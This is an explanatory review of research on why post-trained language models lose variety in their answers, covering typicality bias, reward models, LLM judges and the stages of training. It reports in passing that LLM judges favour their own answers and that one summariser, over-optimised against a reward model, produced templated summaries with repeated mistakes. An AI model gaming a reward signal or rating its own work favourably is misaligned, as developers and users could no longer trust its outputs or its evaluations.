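The version with forward KL gave better answers, and more distinct kinds of answer, than ordinary training. With reverse KL, the gain in distinct kinds was small enough to be due to chance. Neither version restored the variety of meaning in the starting model's answers. This may be because the method evens out probability across exact texts, so a joke with a hundred good rewordings can still get a hundred shares of the probability.

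Sinha and colleagues change the rewards in another way, by dividing each answer's reward by how often the model currently gives that answer. They call this inverse probability scaling. Suppose that a batch of 16 jokes contains 12 puns and four office jokes, each with a reward of 1. Each pun then earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each office joke earns 1/0.25, or 4. Both kinds earn 16 in total, so the pun no longer gains from being common. The balance point is

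p(y) = s(y) / (the sum of all the scores)

HypoSpace is a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, all of them known. Compared with a standard algorithm, the method raised the share of valid solutions that the trained model found from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. These gains are large but depend on the settings. With batches of four, the model found only 18% of the solutions to the cause-and-effect puzzles.

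The method would be harder to use for chatbots. It requires scores that are never negative, and the result depends on where zero is, which Bradley–Terry scores don't fix. With the first section's scores of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, the mugging, espresso and latte jokes would get shares of 61%, 39% and 0%. Adding ten to each score changes the shares to 35%, 34% and 31%. The method also relies on counting repeated answers, so a developer would first have to group them by meaning. Otherwise, if all 16 jokes in a batch are worded differently, each has the same frequency and the scaling makes no difference, even if 12 of them are the same joke. Another approach is to add a separate reward for answers that differ from the rest of the batch.

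### Whether to copy the raters' split

Preference matching would train a model to tell the new joke 55% of the time and the old one 45%, while GX-Chen and colleagues' method would train it to tell each half the time if both were above the threshold. Users may not want either mixture.

The case for matching is strongest when a model is meant to represent a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90/10 split among customers has very different implications from a 20/80 split. A model that simulates customers should reproduce the proportions. But if the manager asks what customers prefer, the chatbot can state the percentages in a single answer. Xiao and colleagues themselves want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

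A 55/45 split in the population does not mean that a given user wants the less popular joke 45% of the time. If the split comes from fixed differences in taste, choosing jokes at random to match it gives fewer people their favourite on any one request than always telling the new joke, as with the pun and the dark joke. If everyone slightly prefers the new joke and the split comes from careless clicking, matching it copies the raters' mistakes. The loss to any one user is small because the two jokes are almost equally good.

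Matching is better justified when millions of people use the same chatbot, because it keeps the old joke in circulation. It does less for someone who wants a different joke from the last one they heard, because independent draws from a 55/45 split repeat the last joke about half the time.

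## Do raters prefer the familiar, and do reward models copy them?

Raters may also make chatbots' answers more alike. If they prefer an answer because its wording is familiar, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give familiar answers higher scores. Zhang and colleagues call this preference for familiar wording typicality bias, and argue that it could cause diversity collapse even with a perfect reward model and optimiser. Raters choose the more predictable of two answers somewhat more often than chance, but that answer is often better written too, and nobody has yet separated the two effects.

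### The typicality hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) draw on several findings from psychology. People tend to like something more if they have encountered it before, which is called the mere-exposure effect. They also tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process, a quality called processing fluency. And they are less critical of information that fits their expectations.

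These findings can be consistent with satiation, because a rater usually sees each answer only once. A joke with a well-worn structure is easy to follow, and the rater moves on before getting tired of it, but a user who hears it at every request does get tired of it. Raters' comparisons would therefore mostly reflect typicality bias rather than boredom.

Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives an answer, and write the score as

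s(y) = q(y) + α × ln ref(y) + noise

where q(y) is the true usefulness of answer y, ref(y) is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher score. The noise is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness separately from its overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They measured typicality by averaging the probabilities from a base model over the tokens in each answer. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far too large to be chance. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other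 in its pair had about a 59% chance of the higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

Most preference datasets have no separate rating for correctness. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four such datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. It was lowest, at 52% to 56%, for summaries that people had compared. Only two of the four datasets are clean tests of human raters, because GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback and another dataset mixes several sources.

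### Familiar or better written

Two equally correct answers can differ in other ways. Suppose two answers to a question about Australia's capital both name Canberra, but one is clear and the other is full of unfinished sentences. Both deserve full marks for correctness, but the unclear answer is less helpful and less probable under a base model. Raters with no preference for familiar text would still choose the clear one, and the HelpSteer analysis would count their choice as typicality bias.

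Length could have a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that confounding features such as length and flattery systematically affect human judgements. The first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, so short texts can look unusual just because they are short. In an extreme case from *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a model answered a request for a story with the single word "Silence", which scored as highly unpredictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini then measured each answer's probability given the prompt, which reduces the problem. But if raters like longer answers for their detail, some of that preference could still look like a preference for typical text.

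Unusual phrasing in a chatbot's answer is also often a mistake. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages from *New Yorker* fiction and in passages that language models wrote from summaries of the same stories. The writers made 8,618 judgements about whether an expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context and whether it was novel. In text by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, the more unusual expressions were less likely to make sense in context, a pattern that human writing didn't show. One of GPT-5's failures was a blessing said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Preference datasets consist largely of answers by language models, so a rater who marks down unusual phrasing will often be right.

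To separate predictability from quality, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Asking a small model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, made them less predictable but also damaged them. In one, a river "hasn't existed for centuries", yet a character asks why it is missing from the map. The researchers then paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read eight pairs from the last two methods without knowing which story was more predictable, and judged the more predictable one better in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. These results are more an illustration than a measurement, because there were only two raters and eight pairs, four of which the researchers had chosen for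 their extreme differences.

The estimate of 0.57 therefore combines a liking for the familiar with a liking for good writing, in unknown proportions. A cleaner test would vary what the raters had seen before and keep the answers the same. Researchers could show half the raters a phrase several times, then ask all the raters to compare the same answers, some of which contain the phrase. If the raters who had seen the phrase chose those answers more often than the others did, familiarity would explain the difference.

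### How a small bias could grow

Suppose for now that the whole effect is bias. Under the KL penalty, the best possible model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(s(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The typicality part of the score contributes exp(α ln ref(y)/β), which equals ref(y) raised to the power α/β. If the reference model is also the base model that measures typicality, the optimum becomes

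p\*(y) = ref(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β) / Z, where γ = 1 + α/β

Equally useful answers differ only in ref(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the lead of answers that were already more common.

For example, four equally good jokes might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is twice β, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 30% to 49%. Without the bias, the jokes would score equally and the KL-penalised objective would leave their probabilities unchanged, so typicality bias could explain a loss of variety among equally good answers.

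The measured α of 0.57 doesn't belong in this formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. Inserting it anyway, with β at 0.1, would give a γ of 6.7, and the most common joke would take 87% of the total. In a 100-token answer, the average log-probability per token is a hundredth of the whole answer's, so γ is 1 + α/(100β) for answers of that length.

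| Penalty strength β | γ if 0.57 applied to the whole answer | γ for 100-token answers if 0.57 applies to the average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.006 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 6.7 |

With a γ of 1.06, the four jokes would end up at about 41%, 30%, 20% and 9%, hardly different from where they started.

Applying 0.57 to the whole answer would also imply that raters have an implausibly strong preference for shorter answers. Twenty extra tokens, each with a probability of 50%, would lower an answer's score by 7.9, so raters would prefer an equally useful answer without them by about 2,700 to 1. In practice, *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that preference data tend to lean slightly towards longer answers.

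The bias could still have a large effect on which kinds of answer a model gives. From Zhang and colleagues' figures, one standard deviation works out to a difference of about 0.6 in average log-probability, which makes each token nearly twice as likely and adds about 0.35 to an answer's score. Suppose a chatbot tells puns and surreal jokes equally often before training, because each pun is more predictable by this amount but there are far more ways to word a surreal joke. If the two kinds are equally good, a model that maximized the training objective would tell puns 59% of the time with β at 1, and 97% of the time with β at 0.1. The exponent γ would be close to 1 in both cases, so for long answers it is a poor guide to how much variety users lose.

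The effect of α, like that of β, depends on the scale of the scores. The HelpSteer estimate measures the raters' bias, but training uses a reward model, whose bias may be stronger or weaker.

### What reward models score highly

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models directly. They gave each one the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply, about 128,000 replies for some models and 256,000 for others. They did the same for the "best" and "worst" thing ever, then checked whether common English words scored higher.

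| Question | Models that scored common words higher | The same, after adjusting for how positive each word is |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The adjustment matters because positive words tend to be common. "Love", for example, is common and also a sensible answer to the first two questions. Once Christian and colleagues adjusted for this, only two models still clearly scored common words higher for the "best" thing, although most still did so for the "worst". Rare words can also score highly. One model's top replies included "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

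Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and Christian and colleagues suggest that some of what the language model learned about which words are common affects the reward model's scores. If so, a reward model could favour typical text even if its raters didn't. However, the study tested one-word replies, which are very different from jokes or essays.

Reward models for images favour the typical more strongly. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, paired a correct but unusual image with a more typical one that got part of the request wrong. One request was for any animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach, and the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. Across 900 pairs covering animals, objects and people, the majority of human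 judges chose the correct image 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the subject. Three reward models trained on human feedback scored it higher only 25% to 62% of the time. Two of them did worse than guessing on every subject, which suggests that they gave extra credit for the familiar animal or object rather than just missing the error.

Roy and colleagues asked people which image matched the prompt better, whereas the reward models learned from which images people preferred. This weakens the comparison, because someone choosing a picture to keep may well take the cat and ignore the branches. The result shows that these reward models are poor judges of unusual but correct images, but not whether they copied a preference for typical images from people or acquired it elsewhere.

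Reward models also respond to the styles of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored 4,800 answers with five reward models. For each of ten language models, they compared an answer's reward with how much more probable the answer was under that model than under the others. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some of these were negative, so a reward model could penalise one model's style and favour another's.

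This bias differs from typicality, because subtracting the other models' probabilities removes whatever is predictable under all of them. It could still reduce variety by pushing a chatbot towards one house style. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up such styles from preference datasets, where a few families of language models wrote many of the answers.

### Reward models for creative writing

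A reward model does not have to favour predictable writing if it is trained on preferences for something else. For one project on writing quality, researchers trained reward models on pairs of passages, one written by a language model and the other an expert's edit of it, with the edit labelled as better. When Saakyan and colleagues scored their own passages with such a model, each one-point rise in the score was associated with about 30% higher odds that a writer would judge an expression creative, meaning that it was novel and made sense.

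The writers' judgements also show that improbable text is not necessarily creative. An expression one standard deviation more unusual, relative to the language models' training text, had nearly twice the odds of being judged creative. But only about 9% of judgements on the most unusual quarter of expressions rated them creative. One that was judged creative, "Even when you're here, you're not here", is made of very ordinary words. A reward model that gave extra points for improbable text would mostly reward text that isn't creative.

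Ordinary raters may not dislike novelty either. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the novel expressions in 450 pairs of passages that experts had compared and 450 that members of the public had compared. Both groups tended to prefer passages with more novel expressions per word, although the result for the public was weaker and of borderline statistical significance. This is some evidence against a strong preference for the familiar, but GPT-5 may have marked phrases that were well written as well as new. The experts compared human writing with AI writing, while the public compared two AI answers, so the difference between the groups may not reflect expertise.

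Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, also found that less predictable sentences scored higher for quality on average. Sui used 28 language models to measure the predictability of sentences by professional storytellers and of the models' own continuations. The correlations with quality were only 0.07 for the human writing and 0.11 for the models'. In about a third of the comparisons, quality scores rose with unpredictability up to a point and then fell.

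A reward model, not readers, produced the quality scores in this study. That model comes from the same expert-editing project that Saakyan and colleagues drew on, so the two studies support each other less than they seem to. Together they show that a reward model trained on experts' edits can favour creative and slightly less predictable prose, but they provide little evidence about the general-purpose reward models that developers use to train chatbots.

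### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model which of two answers is better, instead of fitting a reward model. Any bias in such a judge may come from pretraining or from the wording of the question, so it doesn't show what human raters like. The bias can still affect a chatbot trained on the judge's verdicts.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared LLM judges with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They grouped the pairs by how much more predictable one answer was to the judge, and calculated how often the judge and the users chose that answer. For four of the first six models tested, the judge's choices depended more strongly on predictability than the users' did. Newer Llama models showed the same pattern. For most judges, it made little difference whether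 the judge had written one of the answers, so Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour their own answers because those answers are more predictable to them.

GPT-4 showed the largest preference for its own answers. It agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain the probabilities needed to test whether predictability explained this.

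Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all highly predictable to the judge, and found that judges still clearly favoured their own on coding tasks, though barely on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages. They tended to prefer the less surprising answer, but the correlation between surprise and preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, and an answer's language affected their preference even when both answers were equally surprising.

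Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2026 creative-writing study by Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi in which a judge preferred the typical style of AI writing to the less predictable style of human writers. Like the others, that study examined finished models, so it can't show whether training on preferences created the bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning. The model from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers used each family's base model to measure how predictable the other family's stories were. Stories from the later stages were less surprising per token than those from the same family's base model, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

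Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer, showed every pair in both orders and adjusted for length. They also checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order.

| Judge | Effect of surprise on choosing the "better" story | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
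|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

A negative number in the first column means the judge leaned towards the more predictable story. OLMo-2's judges already leaned slightly that way before any preference training, and the training hardly changed this. Zephyr's judges leaned slightly the other way, if at all.

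The study used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a small change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that training could have moved a judge towards the more predictable story by up to 2.7 percentage points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model favoured the more predictable story by only about 2.6 points on an average pair, so training could have doubled that preference.

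The researchers also point out a flaw in the design. Every pair compared stories from two different stages of training, and stories from later stages were more predictable. A judge that disliked predictability but liked other qualities of the later stories might therefore show no overall preference. When the researchers adjusted for stage on a set of longer stories, some estimates changed sign.

This is fairly weak evidence against Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis. DPO makes preferred answers more probable, so raters' liking for familiar text could change what a model writes without changing which story it picks as better when asked. The results are stronger evidence against a separate worry, that the training that makes a model's writing predictable also makes it mark down originality when judging.

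Training did change how the judges responded to the word "creative". Both base models usually judged an intact story more creative than its scrambled copy, but none of the trained models did so reliably. Most tended to pick whichever story came first. Zephyr after SFT chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". A developer who used that judge to reward originality could train a chatbot to write nonsense.

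## How much variety do language models lose, and at which stage of training?

Language models can lose most of their variety before any rater compares two answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, from the base model to the finished assistants. The assistants kept little more than a third of the base model's variety of meaning, and most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Raters' preference for the familiar can't have directly caused that part of the loss. Some of the loss is welcome because it consists of wrong answers the model no longer gives.

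### What the measures count

The simplest way to measure variety is to sample several answers to one request and calculate what share of the words, or of the short runs of words, are distinct. This method counts rewordings as variety, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the jokes it repeats most often.

Embedding measures are meant to compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The average distance between answers is one minus the average similarity over all pairs.

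Another option is to estimate the effective number of different answers. If a model gives answers of each kind with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

effective number = exp(−[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …])

If a chatbot tells ten jokes equally often, their effective number is 10. If it tells one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the effective number is only 1.6. This formula requires sorting the answers into kinds first. The Vendi score is a similar number calculated from the answers' embeddings, so it doesn't require sorting.

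*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how well such measures agree with human judgement on a test by Tevet and Berant. Paid workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then picked one and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should score the first set as more varied. In a version of the test where wording varied equally in both sets, counts of distinct words identified the more varied kind of set 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. An embedding measure did so 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the task, which makes embeddings a better measure of variety in ideas, though they are still often wrong.

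A measure of variety also has to exclude nonsense, or a model could score well by writing gibberish. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only valid answers. It defines diversity as the effective number of valid answers a model gives, divided by the number that exist. The model that named California 95% of the time effectively gives about 1.2 of the 50 states, so it would score about 2.4%.

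Their work also explains why raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At each step, a few words have most of the probability, and the good words that get too little are mixed in with a long tail of bad ones. A higher temperature takes probability from the top few words but gives much of it to the bad ones.

### Similar compared with what?

The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers comes from Jiang and colleagues, who collected the ratings in Infinity-Chat. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of its requests 50 times each, and they report 25 of the models in detail. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models from the same company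 both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These similarities are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 found between answers to different requests, but answers to different requests, such as a blurb for phone cases and a metaphor about time, would differ whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues describe these random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched comparison.

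In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to make a fairer comparison by searching the same data for pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. They found such pairs either by having a language model sort the answers by main idea or by grouping the answers' embeddings.

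| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request and same model, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61% |

Two answers can therefore have a similarity above 0.8 without sharing an idea. Pairs from the same model still pass that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a real effect remains. A single model's writing style may explain part of the gap, because the 61% comes from pairs by a single model, while the different-idea pairs come from answers pooled across 43 models.

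Jiang and colleagues' most famous example is easier to check, because a reader can note what each answer compares time to. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the answers formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional plot of their embeddings, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had another language model record the comparisons in all 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%.

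The newer models' answers still lacked variety. Among the 617 that offered a single metaphor for time, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which is less varied than an even split between two metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 11 other topics, chosen in advance, and time was among the least varied of the 12. The river example therefore exaggerates how alike answers usually are, but the models' average similarity across all 12 topics was still 0.805.

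Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar answers from different models are. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 answers and took the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from about 22 models if the choice of model made no difference. The observed average of eight is closer to one than to 22.

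All these comparisons are between models. A crowd of people might also compare time to a river very often, as people have done since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Compared with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people recruited online and to seven language models from different developers. They then measured the average embedding distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers.

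| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of words, each suggested by the one before | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models did about as well as people when Wenger and Kenett scored each set of answers for originality on its own. The sameness appeared only when they compared different models with each other. Differences in format explain only some of the gap on the first test. When they kept only one-word answers, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the top score raised their distance on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576.

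Online volunteers may have used chatbots, so Wenger and Kenett also looked at answers that people had given in person before chatbots were common. Those answers were roughly as varied as the volunteers'. However, the study tested only seven models, all from 2024.

The right comparison also depends on the purpose. A crowd is the right standard for judging what happens when millions of people take their ideas from a few chatbots. To judge whether one user gets enough variety, it would be better to compare repeated answers from one chatbot with repeated answers from one person. The 102 people differed partly because they have different lives and tastes, and one person who had to find new uses for a fork every morning for a week might repeat themselves too.

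Chatbots can also make people's own writing more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three older models polish Reddit stories and research abstracts written before ChatGPT (*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). The polished texts varied less in complexity than the originals in 11 of 12 comparisons and more in the other. Ten of the decreases were statistically significant, ranging from about 18% to 50%. The polishing hardly changed the texts' meaning. Variation in complexity has also fallen in stories, local news and computer science abstracts since ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts were already becoming more uniform before then.

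### Early suspicion of human feedback

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from 2022, describes similar behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model said in almost the same words every time that there was no one answer. If the author rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, the text usually reached the same ending. When asked for a random number up to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

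In the post's original title, the author blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later added a correction after several credible sources said OpenAI hadn't trained this model that way. OpenAI had said only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". The correction therefore rules out one algorithm as the cause, but human preferences could still be responsible.

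The post still attributes other cases to reinforcement learning. In one, OpenAI had optimised a summariser too heavily against a reward model, and its summaries all followed the same template and repeated the same spelling mistakes.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the two stages and found, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary, that training with human feedback reduced variety relative to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Because the comparison starts from SFT, it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

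### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could examine earlier stages of training because Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after every stage. They tested 13 versions with seven billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt.

The Think line learns to reason in writing before it answers. Two other models wrote its SFT data, about 2.3 million examples. The Instruct line answers directly, and its 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which automatic checks supplied the rewards. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

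The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, in percentage points of the base model's distance.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of different answers among the 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants. On school mathematics problems it was 1.3. Counts of distinct words often rose instead. For stories from the Think line, the word measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a researcher who counted only words would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

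The Think line lost the most variety on questions that invite different points of view, including a fall of 78% on PRISM. Its answers still contradicted each other quite often, but Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was inconsistent.

They attribute the large fall at SFT to the two teachers, whose answers cover only a narrow range. The Instruct line supports this explanation. Its SFT stage began from the Think model that had already lost 62 points, and training on broader data restored a median of 40% of the loss. SFT therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. But the two lines also differ in starting point and answer format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

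To test whether writing out the reasoning reduced variety, Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. Accuracy fell, especially on harder problems, but variety hardly changed, apart from small rises for stories and one instruction-following test. The loss of variety had therefore become part of the models themselves.

DPO removed far more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line, probably because the Think line had so little left. Because the loss at each stage depends on what came before it, it is hard to determine how much of the total loss each stage is responsible for. The two lines lost variety at different stages but ended with nearly the same amount.

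The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning needn't destroy variety. They were trained without a KL penalty, yet they kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

RL-Zero is a less attractive way to train a chatbot. The models solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Their stories were as varied as the base model's, but a model judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for stories from the finished assistants. RL-Zero didn't reward good writing, so these results don't show what a reward model trained on people's preferences would do to a base model.

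### Sameness from pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness begins even earlier. They think a base model has already learned to favour certain answers, and that SFT reveals and strengthens this tendency.

They first measured four models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families on the 100 Infinity-Chat requests. After SFT, the average similarity of the answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only a little. Exceeding 0.7 is weak evidence of uniformity, because answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7. It is more informative that the requests with the most uniform answers after SFT also had the most uniform answers after DPO and reinforcement learning, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.99.

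Fortier and colleagues next changed the SFT data. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model still settled on favourite comparisons for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though less so for hope. The training examples can't have supplied these favourites directly, so they probably came from the base model.

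They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it was the comparison the model already favoured, its share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%. When it was the sixth most common comparison, its share stayed between 1% and 12%. A food metaphor produced no similar rise. After a training example described time as a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

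Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which is too strong given their own results. The model learned an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Commercial SFT datasets can contain millions of examples, so the phrases a teacher model uses most could easily appear more often than that.

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models without any fine-tuning. When they prompted Llama 3.1 with "Here is a metaphor about time", it produced a wide range of comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, it compared time to a river in 87% of responses. With the same opening, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of responses, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Responses converged less on other topics. For nostalgia, the most common comparison appeared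 in 16% to 31% of responses.

A base model continues whatever kind of text it is given, and clichés may well be common in helpful assistants' replies. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-style text. If chatbots wrote some of that text, part of the "pretraining" effect could come from the preference training of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues didn't trace the favourites to particular pretraining data, and in a preliminary check, how often a comparison appeared in pretraining data didn't predict convergence on its own.

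Their account is compatible with most of what Karouzos and colleagues found. A base model can write in many voices, some of them full of clichés, and SFT makes it use one voice almost all the time. Even if the model learned the river in pretraining, SFT stops users from seeing the rubber band and the worm.

The two studies differ more on whether better SFT data would help. Fortier and colleagues doubt it, but they changed only a few examples at a time. The recovery in the Instruct line suggests that replacing the whole dataset can make a large difference.

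### Variety among good answers

Some of the variety that SFT and DPO remove is not worth keeping. Suppose a base model answers a multiplication problem 16 times, gets it right nine times, and gives a different wrong answer each of the other seven times. A fine-tuned model that gives the right answer all 16 times is much less varied but much more useful.

Karouzos and colleagues measured the fall in variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all answers and then among correct answers alone. They treated the fall among correct answers as real narrowing.

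| Task | Share of the fall that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

Real narrowing does harm even in mathematics, where only one final answer is correct. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample 16 solutions and take a majority vote, choosing the most frequent answer, but this helps little if all 16 make the same mistake. Two of the models solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on a single attempt. The one with twice as much variety among its correct solutions gained 15% from voting, compared with 7% for the other.

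Jokes and stories have no answer key, so they can't be divided the same way. Researchers can instead set a quality standard and measure the variety among answers that meet it, as *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) does. Karouzos and colleagues summarise its result as showing that models trained on preferences keep more variety among their high-quality answers. Fortier and colleagues likewise report that such models can outperform base and SFT models when quality is taken into account.

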